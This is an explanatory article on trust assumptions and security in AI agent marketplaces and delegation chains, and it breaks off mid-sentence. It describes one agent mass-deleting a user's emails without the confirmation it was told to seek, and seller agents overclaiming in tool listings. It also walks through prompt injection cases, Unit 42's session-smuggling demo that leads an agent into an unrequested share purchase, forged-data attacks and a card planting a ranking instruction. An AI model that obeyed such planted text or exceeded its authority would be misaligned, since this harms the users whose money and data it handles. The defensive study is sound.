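# Trust assumptions and security in AI agent marketplaces and delegated tasks

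## Delegated tasks, agent marketplaces and trust assumptions

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal for someone, choosing its own steps. Most agents are built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in which they work. Software gives the model the user's request along with instructions, profile data and memory. The model then produces reasoning, a reply or a call to a tool, which might run a web search, a database query or a script. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format in which the operator of a tool or data source lists what it offers so that agents can use it.

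More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in the month and a half after its September 2026 launch, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Users most often use it for shopping and spend an average of $200 per purchase, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*.

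An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent may do the whole job itself or pass some of it on. The delegator is the party that hands over a task, and the delegatee takes it on. A delegation chain forms when a delegatee hands part of its task to another party.

Suppose a person asks an assistant, agent A, for a report on the home battery market and allows it to spend up to $20. A hires B, a research agent run by another company, for $8. B buys sales figures for $1 from C, a data agent run by a third company. The person has dealt only with A and may never learn that C exists, yet a wrong number from C can end up in the report.

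### What a delegator hands over

Delegating a report to B is a bigger commitment for A than calling a program. A spreadsheet function that adds up a column performs an operation fixed in advance, but B has to decide which sources to read, whether to buy data and from whom, and when the report is good enough. A can't delegate that kind of work without also giving B some power to act.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about who does a task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, sets roles and limits, makes the intent clear, and includes some means of establishing trust. In the battery example, B has the authority to spend the $8 and use whatever files A shares, and is responsible for finding decent sources. Accountability means somebody has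 to answer for the result if the figures are wrong. The definition describes delegation done well; Tomašev and colleagues argue that current systems mostly split tasks up by simple rules and neglect the rest.

They also distinguish atomic execution from open-ended delegation by how much freedom the delegatee has. In atomic execution, the delegatee follows a strict specification for a narrow task, as C does when it returns one table of sales. In open-ended delegation, the delegatee may break the goal down and pursue subgoals it sets itself, which can include hiring others.

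This can cause what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which someone who acts for another has different motives and so withholds information or cuts corners. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their own users, though they note that models have shown something like one in controlled tests. In a marketplace, the problem can arise even if every agent is loyal, because B is loyal to the company that runs it, and that company wants A's money.

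How far A should rely on B depends on trust, which Tomašev and colleagues define as the delegator's degree of belief that the delegatee can do the task within its explicit limits and in line with the implicit intent. Trust in this sense is private, but a delegator can use reputation, the public and verifiable record of a party's past conduct, as evidence. Because trust also depends on the task, A may be right to refuse B a job that involves the person's bank records even if B has thousands of good ratings for summarising news.

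A trust assumption is part of a system's design. It is an unchecked assumption about another party on which the system's security depends. If A's software pays B as soon as a file arrives, the payment depends on the assumption that the file contains sound work, even if A doubts B. Checks tend to replace such assumptions with others. If A sends the file to an independent reviewer before paying, A no longer needs B to be honest, but does need the reviewer to be competent and to have no deal with B.

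### Three kinds of marketplace

An agent marketplace is where people and agents list, find and pay for agents, their services or their add-ons, or where agents trade goods on people's behalf. Markets for tasks are much older than language models. In the Contract Net Protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, one program announces a task, others submit bids that reflect their capabilities, and the announcer picks the most suitable bidder. Tomašev and colleagues treat it as an early market mechanism for getting programs to cooperate, and add that research on multi-agent systems has largely not solved how to enforce accountability. The announcer has only the bids to go on, which works if one organisation wrote all the programs, but much less well if the bidders are strangers who earn money by winning.

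Today's marketplaces differ in what they offer. Skill registries distribute skills, which are installable packages of instructions, often with code, that give an agent a new ability. Some companies call them plug-ins. The Chinese company DeepSeek counts about 35,000 plug-ins for its agent application Harness and is planning an official marketplace for them, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users*. Anyone who installs a skill adds a stranger's instructions to their own agent, and a malicious skill can use whatever access the agent has.

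In a hiring market, agents buy work from other agents or automated services. The seller's software stays on the seller's machines and sends back a result. Circle's *Agent Marketplace*, for example, has more than 600 services that agents pay for per request, without opening an account.

The agent marketplaces most consumers will encounter are goods markets, where an agent shops or sells for a person. NDTV Profit's *Zuckerberg Says Meta's New Muse Wearables Bring 'Personal Superintelligence' Within Reach* (2026) reports that Muse can buy through partners including Walmart, Best Buy and Expedia, but that Amazon has blocked it. In these markets, the principal worries more about whether the agent gets a fair price and buys the right thing than about hostile code.

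One company's product can span more than one of these. OKX (2026), a cryptocurrency exchange, publishes a skill with instructions for using its hiring market, and the public registry that lists the skill shows about 2,000 installs. An agent can therefore start by installing a skill from a registry and then use it to hire strangers on OKX's market.

### OKX's hiring market

OKX opened the market in beta on 30 June 2026. A spokesperson compared it to Upwork, the site where businesses hire freelancers, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). Builders list agents with their services and prices, while people and agents post jobs. Castro (2026) reports in *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* that agents then bid on these jobs, much as in Smith's protocol. Fifty early providers had tried the system in a closed test. A new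 listing has to pass OKX's internal review, according to the rules of a programming contest on HackQuest.

Buyers pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar. They pay per call for standard services. For complex work, the design uses escrow, in which a contract on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party can quietly rewrite) holds the money until the buyer accepts the delivery. If the buyer and seller disagree, a third group of agents, the evaluators, votes on the dispute. Markets can require such voters to put up a stake, a deposit they forfeit for cheating. Each agent has one lasting identity on the blockchain, where it builds a reputation across all its jobs, from calls that cost a few cents to negotiated projects.

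It is less clear how much of this was running at launch. OKX's announcement presented escrow as part of the product, but Castro wrote a day later that escrow and dispute resolution were "coming soon", and that early business was in small repeatable calls such as risk checks and market data. The launch is therefore good evidence that agents can sell cheap lookups to each other, but weak evidence about larger jobs, where the protections matter more.

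Delegation chains do exist on the market. One service there, Foreman, works much like B. According to its builder's description, HackQuest's *Foreman*, the service sells a research dossier on a cryptocurrency token for 0.5 USDT, about 50 cents. It hires three other listed agents to supply trading data, token-holder data and news, and pays each from its own wallet. A standard job takes about 22 seconds. The customer makes one payment and gets back the dossier and a receipt that shows every hire, every amount and proof of settlement. The receipt proves only that Foreman paid its suppliers, not that their data was good.

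### The steps of a delegated task

The battery report goes through seven steps, and each has its own way of resting on something that nobody has checked.

A first has to find B. It can search a marketplace's catalogue or read the description that B publishes under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a shared format through which agents advertise their skills, exchange messages and track tasks to completion. A2A connects agents to each other, whereas MCP connects them to tools. Because a well-formed description can still be false, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is designed to add records of identity and reputation to A2A. Without records like these, A assumes that the listing describes a real service and that the party behind it is who it claims to be.

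A then chooses who will do the work. Tomašev and colleagues list four options: A can do it itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, return to an agent it already trusts, or hire one it has never worked with. Only the last option makes A depend wholly on outside evidence, such as ratings, certificates and B's own sales text. A then assumes that this evidence predicts how well B will do this particular job.

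The next step is authorisation, the decision that a given party may take a given action. Here, A authorises B to spend $8 and perhaps to read the person's earlier notes. A sound rule is privilege attenuation, which means that a delegatee receives no more authority than its part of the task needs, and never more than its delegator has. B should therefore get $8 rather than the whole $20, and C does not need the notes. Even with tight limits, A assumes that B will use what it has received only for the report.

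During execution, B reads a lot of text written by strangers. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Stewart Gloster and colleagues describe an agent that manages someone's inbox. An attacker sends an email telling the agent to pause its task and send the mailbox credentials to an outside address, and the agent may mistake this for a request from its user. Gloster and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A has all three as soon as it opens B's report. Agents can also fail without an attacker. Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails en masse because the inbox was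 so large that the agent lost the instruction. Anyone who lets an agent run unsupervised assumes that it will follow its instructions for the whole job, whatever it reads.

During verification, A decides whether the work is sound. A can inspect the report or pay a third party to do so, but it usually can't inspect C, with which it has no contract. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B check C's work and send A an attestation, a signed statement that something was checked or done. A then relies on B's ability to supervise C. The signature shows who made the statement, but A has to assume that the statement is true.

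The payment method determines who carries the risk. When B buys figures from C per call, C responds to the request by demanding payment, and B pays before seeing the data. Escrow holds the money until the work is approved. In Ethereum's *ERC-8183*, a specification for such jobs, only an evaluator can mark submitted work as completed, which releases the funds. Per-call payment therefore requires trust that the seller will deliver, while escrow requires trust in the judgment of the person or program that can release the money.

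Finally, A leaves feedback on B, and later buyers will assume it came from a real customer who could judge the work. Suppose C's sales figures were wrong and nobody noticed. A gives B a good rating, B keeps buying from C, and the next assistant that looks for a research agent finds B ranked slightly higher.

### How much trust a task needs

Some tasks require almost no trust. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it, and four of them matter most for trust. Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result. A delegator can safely delegate a mathematical proof or a piece of code with automatic tests to a stranger, because a program can check the result, whereas open-ended research requires a trusted delegatee or expensive oversight. Reversibility is how far the effects can be undone. For example, an agent can discard a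 draft email but can't unsend one. Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the harm would be if it went badly. Subjectivity is how much success depends on taste, as with a logo, where a person usually has to look at several attempts.

By these measures, the battery report is an awkward case. Its conclusions are hard to verify and partly a matter of judgement. The person can ignore the text, but payment to C may not be reversible. Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, in which the delegator keeps splitting a task until it can check each piece. A could ask B for the sales figures separately, each with its source, and compare a few against published accounts. This would catch an invented number but do little about a slanted selection of accurate ones, because checking each number separately wouldn't reveal the slant.

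Splitting and checking also cost money. Tomašev and colleagues accept that below a certain size a task isn't worth the negotiation and verification, and that an agent should do it without them. De Rossi and colleagues want security to rise with the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. For the report, the value at risk depends on the reader. A curious householder loses very little if C's figures are off by a third, while someone about to put their savings into a battery maker could lose a lot. B and C do the same work and are paid the same $8 and $1 either way, and they have no information about the reader unless A passes it on.

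## How a false belief becomes an authorised action

Traditional computer security governs which code may run and what it may access. An administrator decides once that a payroll program may read the salary table and send transfers, and the program then does the same job every month. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on agent security, notes that authorisation often substituted for trust. Administrators expected a person or program that had logged in and held the right permission to behave predictably.

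That expectation fails for agents because B decides what to buy after reading whatever C and a dozen websites have sent, so the same permission to spend $8 can lead to a good purchase one day and a foolish one the next. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that one agent's output can become another's instruction, evidence or basis for payment. Each agent is also at risk of prompt injection, because its language model processes the operator's instructions, the user's request and outside text in a single context window, the stretch of text it works from.

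Shi and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a mismatch between how a system establishes trust and how it grants authorisation. If they are right, delegation shifts the main security concern from what code may run to what an agent believes and which other parties it trusts. They offer this as a way to organise known failures and don't claim it is the single root cause.

### The Belief-Intention-Permission model

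Shi and colleagues split an agent's behaviour into parts that software can log. A belief is a statement that the agent treats as true when it plans. An intention is a planned action with its details, its target and a list of the beliefs that justify it. A permission is the system's decision to allow or refuse the action.

A typical failure starts when an agent receives a message and forms a false belief from it. The belief should carry a label that records its source, integrity and age, and the path it took. The agent then forms an intention based on the belief. The permission system confirms that the agent may take this kind of action, so the agent acts and harm follows. Nobody has broken into the system, and the log records an authorised agent taking a permitted action.

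Shi and colleagues analyse a 2025 case involving the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent had permission to read its user's private files and to post public comments, and it needed both for ordinary work. It read a public bug report in which an attacker had hidden an instruction, and then posted private material publicly. Shi and colleagues call such permission checks "belief-blind" because they ignore where the reasons for an action came from.

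Their remedy is to use the labels in the permission check. Each belief receives a score between 0 and 1 for the strength of the evidence, and its source counts as attested, verified, unverified or unknown. The rule for trust is then:

*Trust is high if the evidence score is at least θ and the source is verified or attested. Otherwise trust is low.*

Here θ is a threshold that somebody has to choose. Both conditions must hold, so a plausible claim from an unknown seller has low trust, as does a weakly supported claim from a verified one. The trust-authorisation matrix combines this result with the risk of the action:

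| | Low-risk action | High-risk action |
|---|---|---|
| **High-trust belief** | Allow | Require human approval or further attestation |
| **Low-trust belief** | Allow, but keep the agent to low-risk actions | Refuse |

The failure in the GitHub case belongs in the bottom right cell. Shi and colleagues propose an invariant, a condition that must hold in every run: the agent may not take a high-risk action if the plan behind it cites any low-trust belief. Plans with no verifiable justification are also refused. The paper gives a short proof that the invariant holds if the software labels all input and every plan lists all the beliefs it used. The proof covers only the agent's actions. A verified source can still be wrong, which is one reason to keep a person involved in the top right cell.

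### A payment that every check allows

Suppose C sends B the sales figures that B paid for, but falsely adds that they leave out the largest manufacturer and that a supplier called D sells the missing numbers for $4. B believes this and plans to buy from D, because the report needs complete figures. The payment system approves the purchase because B may buy data and $4 fits within what remains of the $8. B pays D, which belongs to C's owner, and receives numbers it already had.

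C could also obtain the payment through prompt injection. B would then pay D because it believes that someone with the authority to order the payment has done so. The false statement is harder to filter out than an injected prompt because it contains no instruction, and B is doing its proper job on a false premise.

In both versions, C gets B to misuse B's own authority without ever gaining access to B's wallet. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy. Privilege attenuation limits the loss to what B holds, but it doesn't stop B from spending that amount on D.

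If payments count as high-risk actions and C is an unverified source, the invariant would block the $4 payment. It would also block the payment if C were honest and the largest manufacturer really were missing, because the label, the plan and the payment would be identical. B's original $1 payment would be blocked too, since B learned the price and the account to pay from C. Applied strictly, the invariant would stop B from buying anything from a seller that nobody has verified yet.

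An operator could avoid this by classifying small payments as low-risk. B could then trade freely, but the false statement would work again, and C's owner could use it on thousands of buyers, taking $4 from each.

### Agent session smuggling

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, staged a failure of this kind in late October 2025 by connecting two agents through A2A. One was a financial assistant that could look up its user's portfolio and buy shares. The other was a deliberately malicious research assistant that supplied market news.

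The user asked the financial assistant for a briefing on the AI market, and it passed the request to the research assistant. A2A lets two agents exchange several messages in a conversation and remember the earlier ones. The research assistant used this to send extra messages before answering the request, a technique Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling.

In one test, the extra messages were harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant's answers revealed its instructions, a list of its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the research assistant presented additional requirements for the task, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user had not asked for. The news summary arrived as expected both times. The developer's screen showed the extra exchanges, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the summary.

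The research assistant had no permission to trade, but the financial assistant treated the extra requests as part of the job and bought shares using its own permission. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself. The mistake was to assume that an agent hired for news would send only messages relevant to that request. Unit 42 considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents.

The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. Unit 42 staged two scenarios and did not report a success rate. In the second scenario, it assumed that the attacker knew the victim's tools. It had not seen the attack in the wild.

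Unit 42 mainly recommends that a human approve sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, such as a push notification with fixed wording. It also suggests that the client compare each incoming message with the original request and end the session if the conversation drifts from it. Agents could also present signed descriptions of themselves, though Unit 42 accepts that a signature doesn't stop someone from subverting a trusted agent. Under the rule of Shi and colleagues, a signature could help a malicious research assistant, because its source would count as verified. The evidence score and the human approval would then have to stop the purchase.

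### Whether source labels survive a language model

Software can easily label a message when it arrives. But once a language model has read that message alongside forty others and written a plan, nothing in the plan reliably shows which sentence led to it. Shi and colleagues require the planner to list the beliefs it used, but if the planner is a language model, it writes this list itself and may omit the sentence that influenced it. Their system rejects a plan with no list but can accept one with an incomplete list, and they assume in their proof that no incomplete list is accepted.

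A stricter design assumes that everything the model reads influences everything it does afterwards. This closes the gap, but all of B's later plans become low-trust as soon as it opens one unverified web page.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models distinguish data from different sources. When an agent fetches an email, the mail system supplies the sender's name and the sender writes the body. The researchers wrote message bodies that imitated the mail system's own format, so that a model would mistake part of the body for a second email from someone who had never written. They tried this on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Forged records in a common data format fooled the models in 31% to 43% of cases, and forged web page elements did so in 33% to 100%.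 The models accepted even inexact imitations that a conventional program would have treated as plain text.

The same technique worked on three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which mistook a stranger's comment for one by the project's maintainer. All three asked the user for approval before running the command in the comment, but their explanations repeated the mistake, so the request looked legitimate. This matters for the top right cell of the matrix, where human approval is the safeguard. Automatic approval rules also have gaps. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026), 31 of 89 flaws that attackers could reach through skills remained exploitable under the strictest usable settings.

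Existing defences are mostly designed to keep outside text from acting as an instruction, and they do that well. In tests by Choi and colleagues, planted instructions succeeded less than 1% of the time against the best of these defences, while forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time. Adding random characters to field names, so that an attacker can't predict them, cut the success rate of forged records to 3% or less, but this method works only for structured data, not for free text.

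So a label can survive if software outside the model stores it and carries it through each step. Choi and colleagues expect this tracking to stop forged data, provided someone also writes a detailed policy on which data may influence which action. They think such a policy is difficult to write because an agent handles so many kinds of data and action.

The threshold is just as hard to settle. Shi and colleagues give no value for θ and no method for scoring evidence, so whoever deploys the agent must decide both, as well as which actions are high-risk. In the battery example, B's operator would make these choices. The operator loses time and sales if the threshold is high, because B refuses more data and finishes fewer reports. A low threshold mainly harms the person who ordered the report, who can't see the setting.

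### How source tracking performs in tests

Researchers usually measure these defences by the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes. The most common test is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work. A newer test, AgentDyn, has longer tasks in which some instructions from third parties are legitimate, according to *ActGuard* (2026). AgentDyn is closer to a marketplace, where B may have good reason to follow C's directions for using a data file.

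*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison of defences, covering eight benchmarks and three models. One of the defences was CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data apart from the trusted plan. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.6 Luna, CaMeL cut the success rate of the most effective group of attacks from 100% to 36%, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 74% to 57%. On AgentDyn with the same model, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks.

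Li and colleagues' own system, PACE, makes two checks just before each tool call. A source check blocks a consequential call if untrusted text or secret data may have influenced it. An authority check compares the call with what the user's authenticated request allows, including its purpose, target and budget. PACE did better than CaMeL on AgentDojo, with 8% of attacks succeeding and 72% of tasks completed. To see which check did the work, Li and colleagues switched each one on separately, using a smaller model, Qwen-3.8-27B, and a subset of the cases:

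| Checks in use | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Source check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Authority check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full PACE | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The source check alone resembles a strict form of Shi and colleagues' invariant, and it made the agent nearly useless. The authority check stopped almost as many attacks with much less loss of usefulness. This counts against the strong form of the thesis, because in these tests the user's request was a better guide to whether an action was safe than the source of the agent's information was.

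The tested version of PACE can let the authority check overrule the source check, which helps the agent finish its work but gives up the formal guarantee that untrusted text cannot reach the action. PACE reduced the Qwen model's task completion rate by only about three percentage points on the full AgentDyn benchmark, but halved it on the subset in the table. Li and colleagues also searched automatically for attacks that would get past PACE. The search found none in 30 cases, compared with 21 successes without PACE, though a sample of that size is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%.

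Source rules can interfere much less with an agent's tasks if they are specific. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), one set of rules about where data came from reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the share of completed tasks barely changed. The 47.7% figure, for GPT-4o without the rules, comes from the benchmark's published results. The rules relied on information about which targets were legitimate in each task, which a benchmark can supply but a customer often can't.

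Vague requests are also a problem for authority checks. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to the agent. On banking tasks with an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 67% of the time when the user left the most to the agent, 23% in the middle group and 14% when the user had specified everything. A request for a report on the home battery market, with permission to buy any necessary data, is one of the open tasks, and it authorises a payment to D as much as to any other supplier. A could give B a list of approved suppliers, but then B couldn't use a good new one it found during the work.

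### The case for ordinary flaws

Some researchers think this attention to what agents believe is misplaced. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, argues that the more consequential risks lie in the protocols between agents and commercial services. Louck calls an attack structural if it can succeed whichever language model the agent uses, and semantic if its success depends on the model. Louck reports 33 structural vulnerabilities: 11 in CoralOS, a server that coordinates hired agents, 8 in Fetch.ai's uAgents framework, and 14 in AP2, Google's payment protocol for agents.

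In one of them, CoralOS hires an agent from another server and asks which account to pay. It uses whatever address comes back for the escrow, without checking that the address belongs to the hired agent. No language model takes part in this step, so a better model would not fix it. Other flaws are of even older kinds. CoralOS puts an agent's secret key in a web address, which it logs by default. Some payment code checks whether a token is unused and marks it as spent in two separate steps, so two simultaneous requests can both succeed. In Louck's tests of such a race, two processes spent the same token twice in 30% to 57% of trials, and in every trial when Louck synchronised the requests.

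Louck classifies 13 of the 33 flaws as failures to enforce what an authenticated party may do, 9 as timing errors and 4 as exposed credentials. These 26 support the rival view, because the agent's beliefs have little to do with them. Another 6 involve registry content or a payment destination that the software accepts without verification. They closely fit the pattern Shi and colleagues describe, except that an ordinary program, rather than an agent, acts on the false information. The last flaw combines three others.

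The evidence for the 33 flaws varies in strength. Louck demonstrated most of the CoralOS flaws on running systems, but established 13 of the 14 AP2 flaws only by analysing sample code. Three of the 14 are absent from the version in another programming language. The CoralOS payment test stopped before any money moved, and Google's vulnerability reward programme declined the AP2 reports.

Louck's own data also show that beliefs matter. In one attack, a false marketplace description directed agents to send payments to the attacker's account. CoralOS delivered the description in all 1,440 trials, but the models reacted very differently. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large chose the attacker's account in 99% to 100% of trials, GPT-4o in 68% and Llama 3.3 70B in 10%. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Louck credits training for the difference. Size doesn't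 explain it, because Haiku is a small model. However, the test used only three fixed wordings, and an attacker who adapts the text may do better. In *AutoDojo*'s tests of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a filter stopped every fixed attack, but adapted attacks still succeeded 8% of the time.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) supports a position between the two. It examined five protocols and eight combinations of them, and found that many failures appear only when content, delegated authority and tool access cross from one protocol to another. In the battery example, C's reply could reach B through A2A, and B could make payments through MCP. Both protocols might work as designed while C's false statement passes from one to the other and leads B to pay D.

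Operators should probably repair the ordinary flaws first, because the repairs are well understood and work for every model. Louck built a gateway that checks signatures, identities and payments. It blocked most of the attacks routed through it and none of 10,000 harmless requests. It would not have blocked the $4 payment, because B authorised it and the money went to the intended account.

### Bounded delegation and recovery

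In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) expect some false beliefs to get through. They argue that agents undermine four assumptions of conventional security: that developers can specify acceptable behaviour in advance, that they can test for it before release, that failure is exceptional, and that authority passes between clearly identified parties. They compare an agent to an only partly trusted human delegate, so the aim is to limit the delegate's authority and to recover when something goes wrong.

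This requires privilege attenuation, a way for people to interrupt or overrule the agent while it works, and a recovery plan that the agent's operator prepares before deployment. Recovery includes finding the cause, containing the damage, withdrawing access and repairing what the agent changed.

The $8 limit is easy to set for B, but its operator would also need a record that connects the payment to D with the sentence in C's reply, a way to cut off both suppliers, and a list of other reports that used their data. The source labels would be useful here even if they were too crude to decide which payments to allow. An investigator can look through fifty possible causes after a loss, but a permission check that treats all fifty as suspect stops the work.

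Current defences offer little help with recovery. Of the 12 that Chen and colleagues compared, 11 control the use of tools, but only 2 address recovery, both partially. None protects an agent's persistent memory, the notes it keeps from one job to the next. None of the 10 benchmarks they examined measures how long recovery takes or whether each action carries a verifiable record of its source. Their review ends in March 2026, so it doesn't cover PACE. No deployed system yet combines all the layers of protection they recommend.

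The gap in memory protection could cost B's customers money. If B saves a note after the first job that D sells the figures C leaves out, it may go straight to D for the next report on batteries. By then C's reply is no longer in the context window, and unless B stored the source with the note, the claim looks like B's own finding.

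## How agents choose whom to hire

Agents normally find suppliers through listings, although B heard about D from C. Suppliers usually write their own listings, so most hiring decisions start with an advertisement.

### Agent cards and registries

Under A2A, B publishes a description of itself called an agent card, a small structured file at a fixed address on its operator's website. If A knows B's web domain, it can fetch the card directly. Otherwise it needs a registry, which is a searchable catalogue of cards. A2A does not specify how registries work. More than 150 organisations support the protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts it.

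*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how an agent uses a card. The current version of the card has 14 fields, 8 of them required. Some are technical, such as the address for requests. The name, the description and the list of skills are free text, and B's operator can write anything there. No person reviews the card. A's software copies the free text into the context window of A's language model, which then decides whether to send B the task.

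The researchers searched 36.1 million web domains for cards and found 310 valid ones. Two people labelled 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency analysis agent, and its description included an instruction for other agents to make it "the top recommendation" for such tools. The labellers read the cards but never ran the agents, so an agent with a benign card may still do poor work.

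Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested language models as filters. GPT-5.5 flagged 89% of the 28 suspect cards and 5% of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 46% of the benign cards. A filter like this can detect a boast or a planted instruction, but if B's card makes a false but plausible offer of battery market research, nothing in the text shows that the offer is false.

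### Ranking by description

In a large catalogue, A will consider only the first few results, so the ranking matters as much as the card. Most search methods compare the request with each agent's description, and researchers often use descriptions to judge the methods too. *Trade-offs in Decentralized Agentic AI Discovery Across the Compute Continuum* (2026), for example, counts a search as successful if it returns at least one description that matches the requested skill, whether or not the agent can do the job.

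*AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well search methods find capable agents by running the agents. The researchers collected nearly 10,000 agents from public platforms, including OpenAI's GPT store, and made 66,740 test runs, which a language model graded. For specific tasks, 38% of the best search method's top five results could do the task. For broader goals, which are closer to what people ask for, the best result was 23%. These figures may be somewhat low because the researchers ran only about 20 candidates per task and may have missed other capable agents.

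In one test, ranking programs ordered a shortlist of 20 strong candidates. On a 100-point measure of the top choice for specific tasks, the best program scored 67, a random order scored 51, and one program scored 48. Descriptions therefore contain only a little information about performance.

### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how a market can fail when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. His paper, *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of second-hand cars, a lemon being American slang for a bad one. Suppose a town has equal numbers of good, middling and bad cars for sale:

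| Car | Worth to a buyer | Least the owner will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $12,000 | $10,000 |
| Middling | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Bad | $4,000 | $3,000 |

If buyers could see the quality, every car would sell. Since they can't, they offer at most the average value, $8,000, and the owners of good cars refuse. That lowers the average value to $6,000, so the owners of middling cars drop out too, and only the bad cars sell. This outcome depends on the numbers. If the owners of good cars would accept $7,500, every car would sell for $8,000, and buyers of bad cars would overpay.

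In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) argues that a hiring agent can see which skills another agent lists but not its reliability, the probability that its work is correct. Neither an A2A card nor an MCP tool listing has a field for reliability, for the evidence behind a claim, or for when the claim needs rechecking. Listing a skill takes no money or effort, so a poor research agent can publish the same card as a good one, and the hiring agent has to trust both at the same average level.

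This hurts honest providers because reliability costs money. A provider that pays for a stronger model and careful testing earns no more than one that only claims to. The honest provider can cut that spending and become unreliable too, or leave the market if the average price no longer covers its costs. In Mittal's model, where claims are free and nobody checks them, no provider invests in reliability.

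Mittal worries most about "confident-wrong" answers, which are fluent, well formed and false. For instance, a contract-review agent might hire another agent to summarise some clauses. The hired agent runs on a cheap model and returns a well-written summary that mixes up which party must compensate the other. Nothing crashes or times out, so the buyer sees no reason to complain or to choose another agent next time.

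### Mittal's trust layer

Mittal proposes a Trust Layer, a set of records and checks built on top of MCP and A2A. Providers would publish a success rate for each of an agent's skills, along with the evidence for it. For example, a provider might report that its agent summarises a type of clause correctly 91% of the time, and include the name and date of the test, a warning that accuracy falls on long documents, and a 30-day expiry for the claim. Buyers could test the agent on a task whose answer they already know, or accept an attestation from someone who has tested it. The layer would also keep a reputation record and treat old evidence as expired when a provider changes its model.

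Whether this works depends on the incentives. Let *g* be what an unreliable provider gains by passing as reliable. Let *c_H* be what a reliable provider pays to prove itself, and *c* the extra cost that an unreliable provider must bear to fake the same proof. Mittal shows that buyers can tell the two apart in equilibrium if and only if:

*c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H*

The first condition ensures that an honest provider profits from offering the proof, and the second makes faking it unprofitable. If proof costs an honest provider nothing, the two conditions reduce to *c > g*. Suppose a reputation for reliability earns B an extra $3 per job, and a reliable agent can pass A's challenge for 50 cents. Faking the result is then unprofitable only if it costs an unreliable agent over $2.50 more than the 50 cents a reliable one spends.

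Mittal illustrates this with a simulation in which unreliable providers succeed 55% of the time and reliable ones 92%. Half of the providers invest in reliability at the start. Without the layer, buyers' success rate falls to 55% within a few rounds. With *c* at 1.5 times *g*, the rate stays near 92%, and 58% of providers invest. Mittal chose all the parameters and used no language models, so the figures show how the theory works and don't measure a real market.

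The proof assumes that each provider knows how reliable it is, yet Mittal stresses that a language model can sincerely misjudge its own ability. A penalty won't deter a provider from overstating its reliability if it believes what it claims, although a test can still expose the overstatement.

### When agents write the listings

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether selling agents overclaim. They built two markets from real data tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. They ran every tool on 30 products or accounts to learn which of 360 questions each tool could answer. Each seller agent could see a sample of its own tool's output, its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool selected more often, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration. The buyers, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with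 GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions.

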